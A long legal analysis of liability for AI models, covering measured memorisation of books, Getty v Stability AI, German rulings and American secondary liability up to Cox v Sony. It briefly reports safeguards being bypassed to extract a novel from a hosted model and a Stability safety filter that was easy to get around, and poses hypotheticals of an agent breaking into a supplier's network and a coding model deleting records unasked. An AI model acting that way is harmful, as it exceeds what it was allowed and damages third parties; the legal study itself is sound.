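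Researchers can measure how much a model has memorised. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 17 open-weight models on 50 books. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. For the whole continuation to have a 50% chance, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% on average (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5), which a model that merely writes in the right style will almost never do.

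Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024, was the clearest exception. Passages that it would reproduce at least half the time covered 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, against 4.4% for a model of similar size from Meta's first Llama generation. Given only the opening words of the first chapter, it could produce nearly the whole book almost word for word. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B was only 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the first named plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta. J. K. Rowling's publisher could therefore argue that the model contains a copy of her book much more easily than Kadrey could argue it of his.

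Image models appear to memorise much less. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. They found about a hundred near-copies among the 175 million images. This result fits the experts' evidence about repetition in *Getty*, and helps to explain why Getty did not argue that its own photographs were in the weights.

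Closed models also memorise text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter novel from Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro without bypassing its safeguards, and about 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. But memorisation is easier for claimants to show in an open model, because they can run the published file and calculate the probabilities themselves, and the developer cannot add a filter during the lawsuit. The developer can run the same test before publishing the model.

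### Dangerous capabilities, hazardous text and unlawful images

The theory that model weights are an infringing copy does not cover dangerous capabilities in either its English or its German form. A court decides whether something is a copy by comparing it with a protected work, and there is no such work to compare with a model's ability to find weaknesses in a company's network. Smith described the weights as the product of learnt patterns and features, which are also the source of a model's abilities, and ruled that the weights were not an infringing copy under the statute.

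Getty's argument on appeal depends on how the model was made rather than what it contains. If a developer trained a model on stolen hacking tools, reasoning like Getty's would imply that the theft tainted the model. But the theft wronged the owners of the tools, so a company whose network the model later helped break into would be no better placed to sue.

The finding about downloads is easier to apply outside copyright law. If Parliament banned the import of models above some level of danger and a court read "import" as Smith did, the ban would cover a person in Manchester who downloaded one, but not the same person using the model on a server in Virginia. This gap helps developers in copyright cases but would be a loophole in a safety law. The loophole would be limited, because the company running the server could still refuse the request or close the account.

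Memorised hazardous text is closer to the copyright cases. If a model can recite a method for making a nerve agent, the Munich reasoning suggests that the weights file contains the document. In English law, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to possess, without a reasonable excuse, a document or record containing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and it expressly includes electronic records. Prosecutors could argue that a weights file is an electronic record, and Smith's broad reading of "any medium" would give them some support. They could also use the book researchers' method, with the hazardous document in place of the novel.

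There are good reasons to doubt that this would succeed. In *R v G* (2009) the House of Lords limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, and a general-purpose model has many ordinary uses. A developer would also argue that research and commerce are reasonable excuses. American federal law is narrower. It punishes distributing information on explosives and weapons of mass destruction only if the distributor intends it to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A developer that publishes a file for anyone to download normally has neither that intention nor that knowledge.

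The larger difficulty is that copyright protects the author's expression, while the danger comes from the facts. A model that paraphrased every step of the nerve agent method might contain no copy of the document, but it would help a poisoner just as much. Conversely, a model may reproduce a page of an old chemistry textbook that adds nothing to what any library offers. A test for memorised text would therefore miss many dangerous models and flag some harmless ones.

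Unlawful training images are the strongest comparison, because the law forbids the item itself. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected were child sexual abuse material. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, an indecent photograph of a child includes electronic data "capable of conversion into a photograph", and US federal law has a very similar definition. If a model had memorised such a picture, a prosecutor could argue that the weights were such data, and that everyone who passed on the file was distributing the picture.

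The developer would answer that a computer can turn an ordinary picture file into one particular photograph, while weights need a prompt and a starting pattern of random noise, and can produce any number of different results. The rate at which Carlini and colleagues found near-copies also suggests that a picture which appears only once or twice in the data will rarely be retained in the weights. Without proof that a particular image had been retained, the prosecutor would have to argue that training on unlawful pictures makes the model unlawful. Getty made the same kind of argument using section 27, but the 1978 Act has no equivalent provision.

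Getty tried to raise this subject in its own suit, which included a claim that Stability had tarnished its brand. *Getty, Stability AI to see UK trial resume* (Hersey, 2025) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to let Getty add the words "child sexual abuse material" to its written case, mainly because of earlier procedural decisions. So the English courts have not considered whether weights can contain an illegal image. Laws against models built to make abuse images avoid the problem, because prosecutors have to show what a model was made to do, not what is stored in it.

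## Who is responsible for output the user did not ask for

Getty lost its argument about the weights file but won part of its trade mark claim, which was about the pictures that Stable Diffusion generated. Some of them had a watermark from Getty Images or its iStock brand, the logo that the agency prints across its photographs so that people cannot use them without paying. Users did not want watermarks, which spoil a picture, and the parties disagreed about who was responsible for them.

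A trade mark identifies the business that supplies a product. Under section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994, a business infringes a mark if, in the course of trade, it uses an identical sign for identical goods or services, or a similar sign in a way that is likely to confuse the public. It can also infringe by harming or taking unfair advantage of a well-known mark's reputation. In every case the business must itself have used the sign, and Stability said that only its users had done so.

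### The test of control

Under the test set by the EU's top court, whose older trade mark rulings English courts still apply, using a sign involves "active behaviour and direct or indirect control of the act constituting the use". The court reasoned that only someone who controls the act can stop it. Stability relied on three rulings in which the defendant had not used the mark.

In *Google France* (2010), Google let advertisers show their advertisements to people who searched for other companies' brand names. It stored the names as keywords and charged for the service, but the court held that it had only created the technical conditions for the advertisers to use the marks. In *Daimler* (2016), a garage that was no longer an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer tried to remove online advertisements that still described it as one. The court held that the garage was not liable for websites that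 ignored its instructions or acted on their own initiative. In *Coty* (2020), Amazon stored and dispatched perfume for another seller without knowing that it infringed a trade mark. The court held that only the seller had used the mark, because only the seller was trying to put the perfume on the market.

Getty replied that Stability had done much more than these defendants, because it had trained the model, could have removed watermarked pictures from the training data, and had offered the model to the public. Smith agreed in the trade mark part of the judgment.

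Stability's counsel first told Smith that the user was completely in control of the model, but he accepted under questioning that this was an overstatement. Smith adopted the explanation Professor Hany Farid, an expert witness, gave in cross-examination, which was that users choose the prompt, and gain more control by making it more detailed, but do not choose the training data. If that data had contained no dogs, a user who asked for a dog would never get one. Farid contrasted this with the editing program Photoshop, where the user places every pixel. A Stable Diffusion user loses control over the output after pressing the button to generate it.

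The experts agreed that engineers do not directly control everything a model does, but control much of it indirectly through the training data. They also agreed that the model produced watermarks because it was trained on pictures that carried them. Getty's counsel asked Professor Brox whether the watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove those pictures, and he answered, "Yes; that is my guess." Since no user wanted a watermark, Smith found that only Stability had any meaningful control over whether one appeared.

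On this reasoning, a developer can have control through decisions it took before the user touched the model. That is hard to reconcile with the EU court's remark that whoever controls an act can stop it, since Stability could not stop a copy on someone else's computer from adding a watermark. Smith's reasoning implies that Stability could have prevented the watermark earlier by choosing different training data. *Daimler* may not help a developer that tried to filter its data and failed, because the garage in that case had asked independent companies to stop doing something, whereas Stability itself had trained the weights that produced the watermarks.

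### Hosted and downloaded copies

Stability had more control over people who used the model on its servers than over those who downloaded it. The server users paid for access through DreamStudio or the API, and Stability's software checked their prompts and the resulting pictures. If a picture failed the check, the user got an error message. The software also looked for celebrity names in prompts and reworded the prompts where necessary, to prevent fake news pictures. People who downloaded the model could run it without any of these checks.

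Smith accepted this difference but held Stability responsible for both kinds of use of version 2.0 and later. Stability had trained those versions from scratch, chosen what went into the dataset and which filters to apply, and written the code that people downloaded with the weights. For v1.x, it was responsible only for the hosted service, because CompVis had posted the downloadable files.

She also held that pictures generated on a user's own computer were goods that Stability had put on the market. Stability provided these users with a different service, because it supplied software and did not make pictures for them. But the goods were the same however the user got the model, so Stability "offers and puts synthetic images bearing the Signs on the market". Stability argued that making a picture at home was a private act outside trade. Smith rejected this argument because it depended on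 the user having total control.

A developer does not avoid responsibility for a model's output by leaving its training data unfiltered. Smith listed Stability's choice of filters among her reasons for holding it responsible, but she also held it responsible for the hosted versions of v1.x, which it had offered to the public before it took steps to filter out watermarks.

### Why the licence terms did not help

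The licence for the downloadable model and the terms of the hosted service made users responsible for the images they generated. Smith doubted that the average user would read these terms closely. Her main point was that even if every user had read and remembered them, Stability would still have controlled the images in fact, because it chose the training data.

The terms also mattered to how customers would understand the watermark, since a sign infringes only if people take it as a message about trade. Stability argued that users knew the pictures were their own work. Smith accepted that users knew the model was responding to their prompts, but thought that someone who had not asked for a watermark was most unlikely to believe that he alone was responsible for it.

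Stability had a narrower argument about prompts containing the words "news photo", which tended to produce Getty watermarks. It argued that users who wrote these prompts had gone beyond the model's intended scope, because the documentation said that Stable Diffusion was not meant for true representations of people or events. Smith thought that people who downloaded the model would probably understand this, but many DreamStudio users would not. She said that "out of scope use is not misuse" and that neither group would see the watermark as their own doing.

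A licence may still matter in a dispute between a developer and its user, for example if it requires the user to cover the developer's losses. Getty was not a party to the licence, and the victim of a cyberattack would not be one either.

### What Getty could prove

Getty had to show, for each version of the model, that somebody in the United Kingdom had generated at least one watermarked picture (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It relied on its own experiments and on pictures that members of the public had posted or complained about.

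Getty's legal team typed prompts into several versions of Stable Diffusion and collected the watermarked results in a 101-page document. Some prompts copied the captions of Getty photographs word for word, and others reworded them or were loosely based on them. Simpler prompts contained "news photo" or "vector art" (a style of flat, clean-edged illustration). According to World IP Review, Stability complained that Getty's lawyers had picked out the worst results after "hammering away at the model".

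Smith accepted much of this objection. She found no evidence that any ordinary user had used Getty's captions as prompts, whether copied, reworded or adapted, so she disregarded the pictures those prompts produced, including one of Barack Obama with an almost perfect Getty Images watermark. But she accepted the "vector art" and "news photo" prompts, because real people had used those words.

The public evidence consisted mostly of messages from 2022 and early 2023. A Reddit user had asked for vector art and got the iStock logo all over the result. Someone on Mastodon had wanted a drawing of the northern lights and kept getting night photographs with Getty watermarks. In October 2022 a man in the United States wrote to Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures. He asked whether he could legally use them and how Stable Diffusion licensed material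 from Getty. Smith still treated his message as good evidence of how British users might react.

The judge was satisfied that at least one person in the United Kingdom had come across a watermark from v1.x and from v2.x. Faegre Drinker's summary therefore goes too far in saying that Getty failed to show any such pictures outside its own tests. That is true only of the later versions, XL and 1.6. CMS makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments showed the model could be pushed into producing watermarks, but that Getty could not show that any UK user of the later versions had got one.

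Smith compared individual watermarks with Getty's registered marks, because the model renders the logo slightly differently each time. The clearest Getty watermark from real use was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden and seemed to read "imaiges". The extra letter kept it from being identical to the mark, but it was similar enough to confuse people. Even users who understood how the model worked might conclude that Getty had licensed its photographs to Stability for training.

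| Version | iStock marks | Getty Images marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Infringed, for hosted use only: identical sign, and likely confusion | Not infringed: Getty relied on no suitable picture from these versions |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Not infringed: Getty's experiments produced no iStock watermarks | Infringed by version 2.1: likely confusion |
| XL and 1.6 | Not infringed: no evidence of a watermark in real use | Not infringed, for the same reason |

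The finding about version 2.1 matters most to open-weight developers, because Smith found a likelihood of confusion among people who downloaded the model as well as those who used it on Stability's servers.

Getty won little in practical terms. It had not tried to estimate how many infringing watermarks British users had generated, and Smith said that the number was unknowable. After she circulated the judgment in draft, Getty asked her to consider 17 more pictures. She refused because Getty had made no submissions about them at trial. After Stability filtered the training data for version 2, that version produced no iStock watermarks in the experiments, which suggests that the filter worked at least in part.

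### Abuse images and the harm to Getty's reputation

Getty also argued that Stable Diffusion damaged its reputation by putting its watermark on objectionable pictures. Its written case referred to "pornography, violent imagery, and propaganda". As part of this claim, Getty tried to add child sexual abuse images to its case. Stability objected that the allegation came very late and was hard to test because of the laws on making such images, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Round 1 in titanic AI battle goes to Stability AI*. World IP Review reports that Getty had accused Stability of trying to avoid a "PR disaster". Smith ruled that the allegation fell outside Getty's written case, and Getty's challenge failed on 16 June 2025, the day before the trial was due to resume, as Hersey notes.

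At trial, Stability quoted against Getty a statement its counsel had made in the failed appeal. She had told the Court of Appeal that Getty was not suggesting Stability was criminally responsible for what a minority of users did with the model. She said that the people who prompted it to produce abuse images committed the offence, and that users likewise chose the prompts that led to other pornography and violent pictures. Stability argued that if users were responsible for those images, they should also be responsible for watermarks that appeared in response to harmless prompts.

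Smith replied that Getty's statement was true but "not the full story", because a watermark, unlike pornography or violent images, may appear when the user has not tried to generate it. Whether customers feel responsible for an image may therefore depend on whether they meant to generate it.

This distinction has limited use outside trade mark law, because Smith was considering what an average customer would think about a watermark. She did not have to decide who is liable for harmful pictures that a user asks for, and neither side argued the point. Getty had also made its concession to win a procedural appeal.

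The reputation claim failed for lack of evidence. English law requires proof that the use of the sign changed customers' economic behaviour, or was seriously likely to. Getty suggested in its written case that people would use Stable Diffusion to get Getty-like pictures without paying. Smith pointed out that anyone who did this and got a watermark would only have exchanged one unusable picture for another. The suggestion that Stability was profiting from Getty's reputation failed because nobody wanted the watermarked pictures.

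Getty based its allegation about pornography on pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus, some showing her partly undressed, that it had generated with "news photo" prompts. Stability said that Getty's lawyers had made at least 1,000 pictures of her and that only 19 had watermarks. Getty had no example of a watermark appearing on a pornographic picture in real use. Smith thought there would have been a great many complaints if children looking for pictures of pop stars had been getting such results.

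In April 2024 a professor told Stability that its safety filter was easy to get around. In the internal discussion that followed, an employee worried that two colleagues had produced sexual images on DreamStudio "in like two seconds". A Stability witness agreed that the problem might be worse with downloaded copies.

Smith inferred that most pornographic output probably came from people who were trying to produce it, usually with downloaded copies. Such a person could not reasonably think that a stray watermark was a message from Stability or Getty. The conduct of users who escaped the company's safeguards therefore helped Stability defeat this part of the claim, but only because the claim depended on what those users would believe.

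### German and EU law

In the Munich case about song lyrics, the court held OpenAI responsible even though ChatGPT's users had asked for the lyrics. OpenAI argued that the users had produced the copies. But the prompts contained almost none of the text, and OpenAI had chosen the training data, was responsible for the models' design and for what they had memorised, and ran them itself. The models had therefore largely determined the output.

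The Munich court's reasoning is close to Smith's on control, but it extends to output that the user asked for. Smith relied on the fact that nobody wanted a watermark, while the Munich court relied on how little the users had put into the prompt. Someone who types only a song's title wants the lyrics but has not supplied them, unlike someone who pastes the song into a chatbot and asks for it back.

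Another Munich ruling concerned false statements. On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. London Freelance Branch's *Google is liable as publisher of 'AI' output* reports that one summary said a company was known for dubious business practices. The court held that Google had adopted these claims as its own and could not pass them off as other people's search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, add that the court rejected the defence that users can check the information. That defence resembles Stability's reliance on its licence terms, and it failed for a similar reason: a warning to users does not change who produced the statement. Google said it would appeal, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

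In *Like Company v Google*, the EU's top court is now considering, among other questions, whether output that a user's prompt calls up is attributable to the provider (Stephenson Harwood, *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*). The case was brought by a Hungarian publisher of news websites, which complains that the Gemini chatbot retrieved its articles from the web and reused them in answers.

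In the publisher's example, a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini described a pool measuring 25 by 15 metres and critics who feared for the animals. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, none of this was in the article. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, emphasises that the prompt asked for a particular publication, so the user had asked for the reuse but presumably not for the invented pool.

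Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he would hold a chatbot provider responsible for unlawful reuse if the reuse is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter the reuse credibly and effectively. He thought that an answer infringes only if it recognisably reuses the article's wording or style, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably does not meet this test. The judges do not have to follow the opinion.

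Neither of these situations depends on what the user wanted. The second would be difficult for a developer of downloadable models if courts extended it beyond online chatbots, because the developer cannot add countermeasures to copies that people already have. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) does not go that far, and it deals with live retrieval of news articles. Szpunar also warned in it that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of the consequences of AI.

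### The American requirement of volitional conduct

American copyright law makes it harder to hold a company directly liable for what an automatic system does. The defendant must have engaged in volitional conduct, meaning that its own conduct directly caused the copying, though it need not have intended to infringe. The rule began with *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a critic of Scientology posted the church's texts through an internet provider whose computers automatically copied everything users sent. The court held that this copying did not make the provider a direct infringer.

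In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its own servers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button and the system copied automatically. It compared the company to a shop that lets customers use a photocopier. The company had chosen which channels customers could record, but the court found that choice too remote from the copying to make the company the copier. By the same reasoning, a developer's choice of training data may be too remote from any copying in a model's output.

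A claimant could argue, however, that a developer is responsible because it chooses the content when it assembles the dataset. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held a property website directly liable for photographs that its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection, but not for photographs that others had supplied to its listings. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), defended the volitional conduct rule but thought that a video-on-demand service differs from a photocopier because it chooses the content. The developer would answer that nobody selects an individual picture from billions, and that a model usually generates something new.

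The rule is hard to apply to unrequested output because it depends on somebody having asked for the copy. If a model reproduces a photograph in reply to an unrelated prompt, the user ran the model but did not choose the photograph. The developer did not choose to produce it then either. An American court might hold that neither directly infringed, or might look for the nearest cause of the copy, which would often be the weights. If the user had downloaded the model, the developer could also argue that its own computers played no part in making the copy. The claimant would then usually need a theory of secondary liability, which requires an infringing user.

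### Harm that surprises the user and harm the user seeks

Suppose a small company downloads a coding model and asks for a program to back up its files, and the program deletes a customer's records, which nobody at the company asked for. Smith's reasoning would help the customer argue that the deletion was partly the developer's doing, because the developer's training had produced the behaviour. The developer could not rely on the model running on someone else's computer, or on a licence that made users responsible for output.

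But the customer would have to prove more than Getty did. Trade mark infringement does not require fault, so once Smith had found that Stability was using the sign, Getty did not need to show that Stability had been careless. In a negligence claim, proving that the developer controlled the training data is only a first step. The cause may also be harder to identify. Everyone in *Getty* understood where the watermarks came from, but a developer may not know why a large text model deleted the records. The customer's failure to check the program before running it would also weaken its claim.

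If another company had fine-tuned the model before the accident, control might have passed to that company. Smith attributed the watermarks to whoever had taken responsibility for the training data, and she noted that downloaders could train the model on their own data. If the fine-tuning caused the deletion, then by her reasoning the company that did it would be responsible. The original developer would be a better target for a claim if its weights already behaved the same way.

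If a criminal asks the same model for a program that destroys files on other people's computers, he gets what he asked for, and Smith's distinction suggests that he is responsible. The developer may still have played a part. Farid's example of the dogs applies to dangerous capabilities as well, since a model that had learned nothing about attacking computers could not help the criminal. The experts in *Getty* also agreed that a model trained on violent or sexual pictures can produce them. The user's intention makes him responsible too, but the law has to decide separately whether it relieves the developer of responsibility.

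The Munich lyrics ruling shows that a court can attribute output to the developer even when the user deliberately sought it. A victim could point out that the criminal contributed one sentence while the model supplied the working program. The comparison is limited because OpenAI ran the model on its own servers and the unlawful act was reproducing the lyrics, whereas the criminal's program does no damage until he uses it.

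Some cases fall between these two. A security tester might tell an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to look for weaknesses in her employer's network, and it might also break into a supplier's network. She asked for an attack, but not on the supplier. Smith's treatment of the "news photo" prompts suggests that using a model beyond its recommended purpose does not make the user responsible for every result. As agents choose more of their own steps, the harmful step will more often be one that nobody requested.

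It may be hard to prove whether a user sought the harmful output. A developer has no record of what people typed into a downloaded model, and a user who caused harm on purpose has a motive to claim that the output surprised him. But both sides can download the same weights, run the prompt he says he used and count how often the harmful output appears. The court in *Getty* gave weight to experiments only where the prompts resembled those that ordinary people had used, so a victim trying to show that a model is dangerous to innocent users should begin with ordinary requests.

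## Liability for what users choose to do: from Betamax to Cox v. Sony

When someone deliberately uses a model to make an infringing picture, the copyright owner can sue that person. But users are numerous, hard to identify and rarely rich, so owners would rather sue the company that supplied the tool. American courts have heard such suits for more than a century. The Supreme Court's three main rulings concern a video recorder, two file-sharing programs and an internet service, and trial judges now apply those rulings to AI companies.

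### The video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony in 1976 over the Betamax, a home video recorder. They argued that Sony was liable because it sold the machine knowing that buyers would record films from television, not because it had copied anything itself. The Ninth Circuit agreed, finding that the recorder had no substantial lawful use and that people mainly used it to infringe.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four in *Sony v. Universal* (1984), which lawyers call the Betamax case. The majority borrowed its rule from patent law, which makes a company liable for the infringement that follows if it sells a part made especially for infringing a patent, but not if it sells an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the patent owner could control the trade in goods it did not invent. The Court gave makers of copying equipment the same protection if the equipment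 is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Betamax met this test because most people who owned one used it to record a programme and watch it later. Some copyright owners did not mind this, and the Court held that it was fair use even when the copyright owner objected.

The majority did not weigh the Betamax's benefits against its harms. It noted that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale. An open-weight developer has about as little contact with people who download its model, whereas a company that hosts a model handles every request its users make.

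### The file-sharing programs

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from one another's computers. The files did not pass through the companies' servers, so the companies could not see who copied what. Users exchanged billions of files a month, and the film and music companies that sued produced a study in which nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, because their software had lawful uses and they did not know about particular infringements at a time when they could have stopped them.

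The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Justice Souter explained that the Betamax rule only stops a court from inferring bad intent from the product and its uses. If a company's words or conduct show that it distributed a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", it is liable for the resulting infringement by users, even if the product also has lawful uses.

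The evidence against the two companies was strong. Both had aimed their programs at former users of Napster, an earlier music-sharing service that had lost in court, and had helped users who asked how to find and play copyrighted films. Neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both made their money from advertisements in the programs, so they earned more when people copied more. Souter gave limited weight to the missing filters and the advertising income because neither would prove intent without other evidence. By that reasoning, a developer does not induce infringement merely by releasing a model without filters, though the omission could support other evidence that it wanted infringing output.

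The justices disagreed about how much lawful use a product needs. Justice Ginsburg, with two others, doubted that Grokster and StreamCast had shown enough. Justice Breyer, also with two others, thought lawful use of roughly 10% of the files was enough, because the share of clearly authorised recording in the Betamax case had been similar.

### The internet connection

Cox, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), sold internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music and other record companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to look for people sharing songs illegally, and over about two years MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each notice identified an IP address, the number assigned to a subscriber's connection. Cox could match the address to an account, but it could not tell who in a household or coffee shop had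 used the connection.

The two sides disagreed about how seriously Cox had taken the notices. Cox warned subscribers, suspended those who received more notices, and considered ending their service after 13 notices. It said this system had stopped 98% of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. Sony replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also quoted Cox employees who did not want to act on notices and lose the revenue.

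A jury found Cox liable for wilful infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 a work. These were statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving its losses. The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for several south-eastern states, threw out the award and ordered a new one, but it upheld the finding of contributory infringement. It held that supplying a product knowing that the recipient will use it to infringe is enough for contributory liability.

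On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing inducement, meaning that the company actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, or tailoring, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

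Thomas began with the Copyright Act, which makes infringers liable but does not mention people who help them. Congress usually says so when it wants to make helpers liable, so the Court was "loath to expand" this liability beyond the forms it had already recognised. Thomas found two, inducing infringement in *Grokster* and supplying something tailored to infringement in the Betamax case. Both have a counterpart in the patent statute, and Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes the ruling as continuing the Court's long habit of treating copyright and patent law in parallel.

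Thomas then explained why knowledge does not prove intention. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), a company had made an unauthorised film of *Ben-Hur* and supplied it for public showing. The Court held the company liable because it had advertised the film for that use, but added that a seller's indifferent knowledge of what a buyer might do would not have been enough. The Betamax majority refused to make a company liable merely for selling equipment that it should have known customers might misuse, and in *Grokster* the Court refused to do so merely for failing to prevent infringement. Sony's case was that Cox knew about infringement and did too little to stop it, and Thomas held that even the two together were insufficient. He did not have to decide whether Cox's warnings were sincere, because Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

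Sony's best argument relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which gives internet providers a defence if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. That defence seems pointless if providers are not liable for serving those infringers. Thomas answered that the statute creates defences and does not make anyone liable. That is correct, but it leaves the defence with almost no use, as Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing.

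The ruling changed the law in most of the country. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the majority seemingly rejected a 50-year-old test that made a company liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

### Justice Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had restricted liability without good reason. In *Grokster* the Court had expressly left room for other rules from judge-made common law. She would have kept one of these, aiding and abetting, which makes a person liable for intentionally helping someone do wrong.

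In her view, knowledge can sometimes prove intent. If a man hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone, a court may treat him as having intended the shooting, even if he did not want it. But the knowledge has to be specific, a requirement she drew from two recent Supreme Court rulings, one on terrorists' use of Twitter and one on American guns that reached Mexican drug cartels.

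Sony failed her test because Cox did not know who was infringing. After several notices about a family home, Cox could be nearly certain that someone would infringe there again, but it could not tell whether that was a parent, a child or a neighbour using the Wi-Fi. It knew even less about the smaller internet companies that resold its service to thousands of customers. She objected that the majority had gone far beyond these facts. Under its rule, she wrote, a provider would not be liable even if it sold a connection to a customer who said that another company had just cut him off for years of piracy.

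Her opinion is not binding, since seven justices rejected aiding-and-abetting liability in copyright. It may still be useful in other fields where such liability is established, because it is a worked example of how a court would judge a supplier's knowledge.

### What judges have done with *Cox* in AI cases

Before March 2026, judges had let contributory claims against AI companies proceed based on what the companies knew or should have known. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a law firm's case summary, reports that music publishers' claims proceeded because they alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to give users song lyrics. In the newspapers' litigation against OpenAI in New York, Judge Stein required only that the company should have known of users' infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025)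 warned that *Cox* might make this standard a legal error.

OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claims after the ruling. The New York Times gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026), and other publishers did the same. In August Stein dismissed the publishers' claims that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. He also refused to let two newspapers add new theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for the late change (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The publisher Ziff Davis may try again over newer models such as GPT-5. Because the publishers conceded the main point, Stein did not have to analyse how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. But it is telling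 that well-funded claimants with years of evidence about ChatGPT did not think they could show inducement by OpenAI.

Claimants have done better when they could point to something specific that the company did. *Nazemian v. NVIDIA* concerns NeMo Megatron, a toolkit that NVIDIA's customers use to build language models. NVIDIA (2026) argued in its brief that *Cox* protected the toolkit because it was a general-purpose platform with many legitimate uses. The plaintiffs, who are authors, directed their claim at a few scripts in the toolkit that downloaded The Pile, a dataset that included a collection of about 196,640 books, and prepared it for training.

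On 5 May 2026 Judge Tigar let the contributory claim continue on both grounds, tailoring and inducement. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he considered only the scripts when assessing tailoring, and the plaintiffs allege that these had no purpose except to speed up infringement. He also thought that writing and distributing code to fetch pirated books could be inducement without any advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses that he was ruling on the complaint alone, so NVIDIA may yet show that the scripts had lawful uses.

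Advertising was decisive in *Disney v. MiniMax*. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, a hosted service that makes pictures and short videos, promoted as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), MiniMax showed the studios' superheroes in its own advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the service with pictures of the same characters. In late May a federal judge in California held that this was enough to allege inducement. The film company in *Kalem* had also advertised the infringing use.

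Midjourney, whose image generator also runs on its own servers, wants a judge to dismiss a similar claim by Disney and Warner Bros. In its last brief, of 25 August, it argued that the studios had no example of clear, affirmative encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The studios answer, according to Law360, that *Cox* does not prevent a claim that a company intentionally promoted infringement. Nobody disputes that legal point, so the motion should depend on what Midjourney did to promote its service.

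One early ruling is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer sent Twitter more than 100 notices about his pictures and alleges that the company ignored them all. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a California judge let his claims proceed and distinguished *Cox* because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. But Thomas held that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it does not prove intent. Doing nothing is only the extreme case of doing too little, so other judges may not follow the California ruling.

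### Vicarious liability

A company can also be vicariously liable for a user's infringement, even if it neither intended nor knew about it. The claimant must show that the company had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. A flea market owner, for example, may be liable for stallholders who sell pirated tapes, because he can throw them out and he earns money from the customers they attract.

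The Supreme Court did not consider vicarious liability in *Cox*. The jury had also found Cox vicariously liable, but the Fourth Circuit reversed because Cox had not profited directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Sony's appeal on that point.

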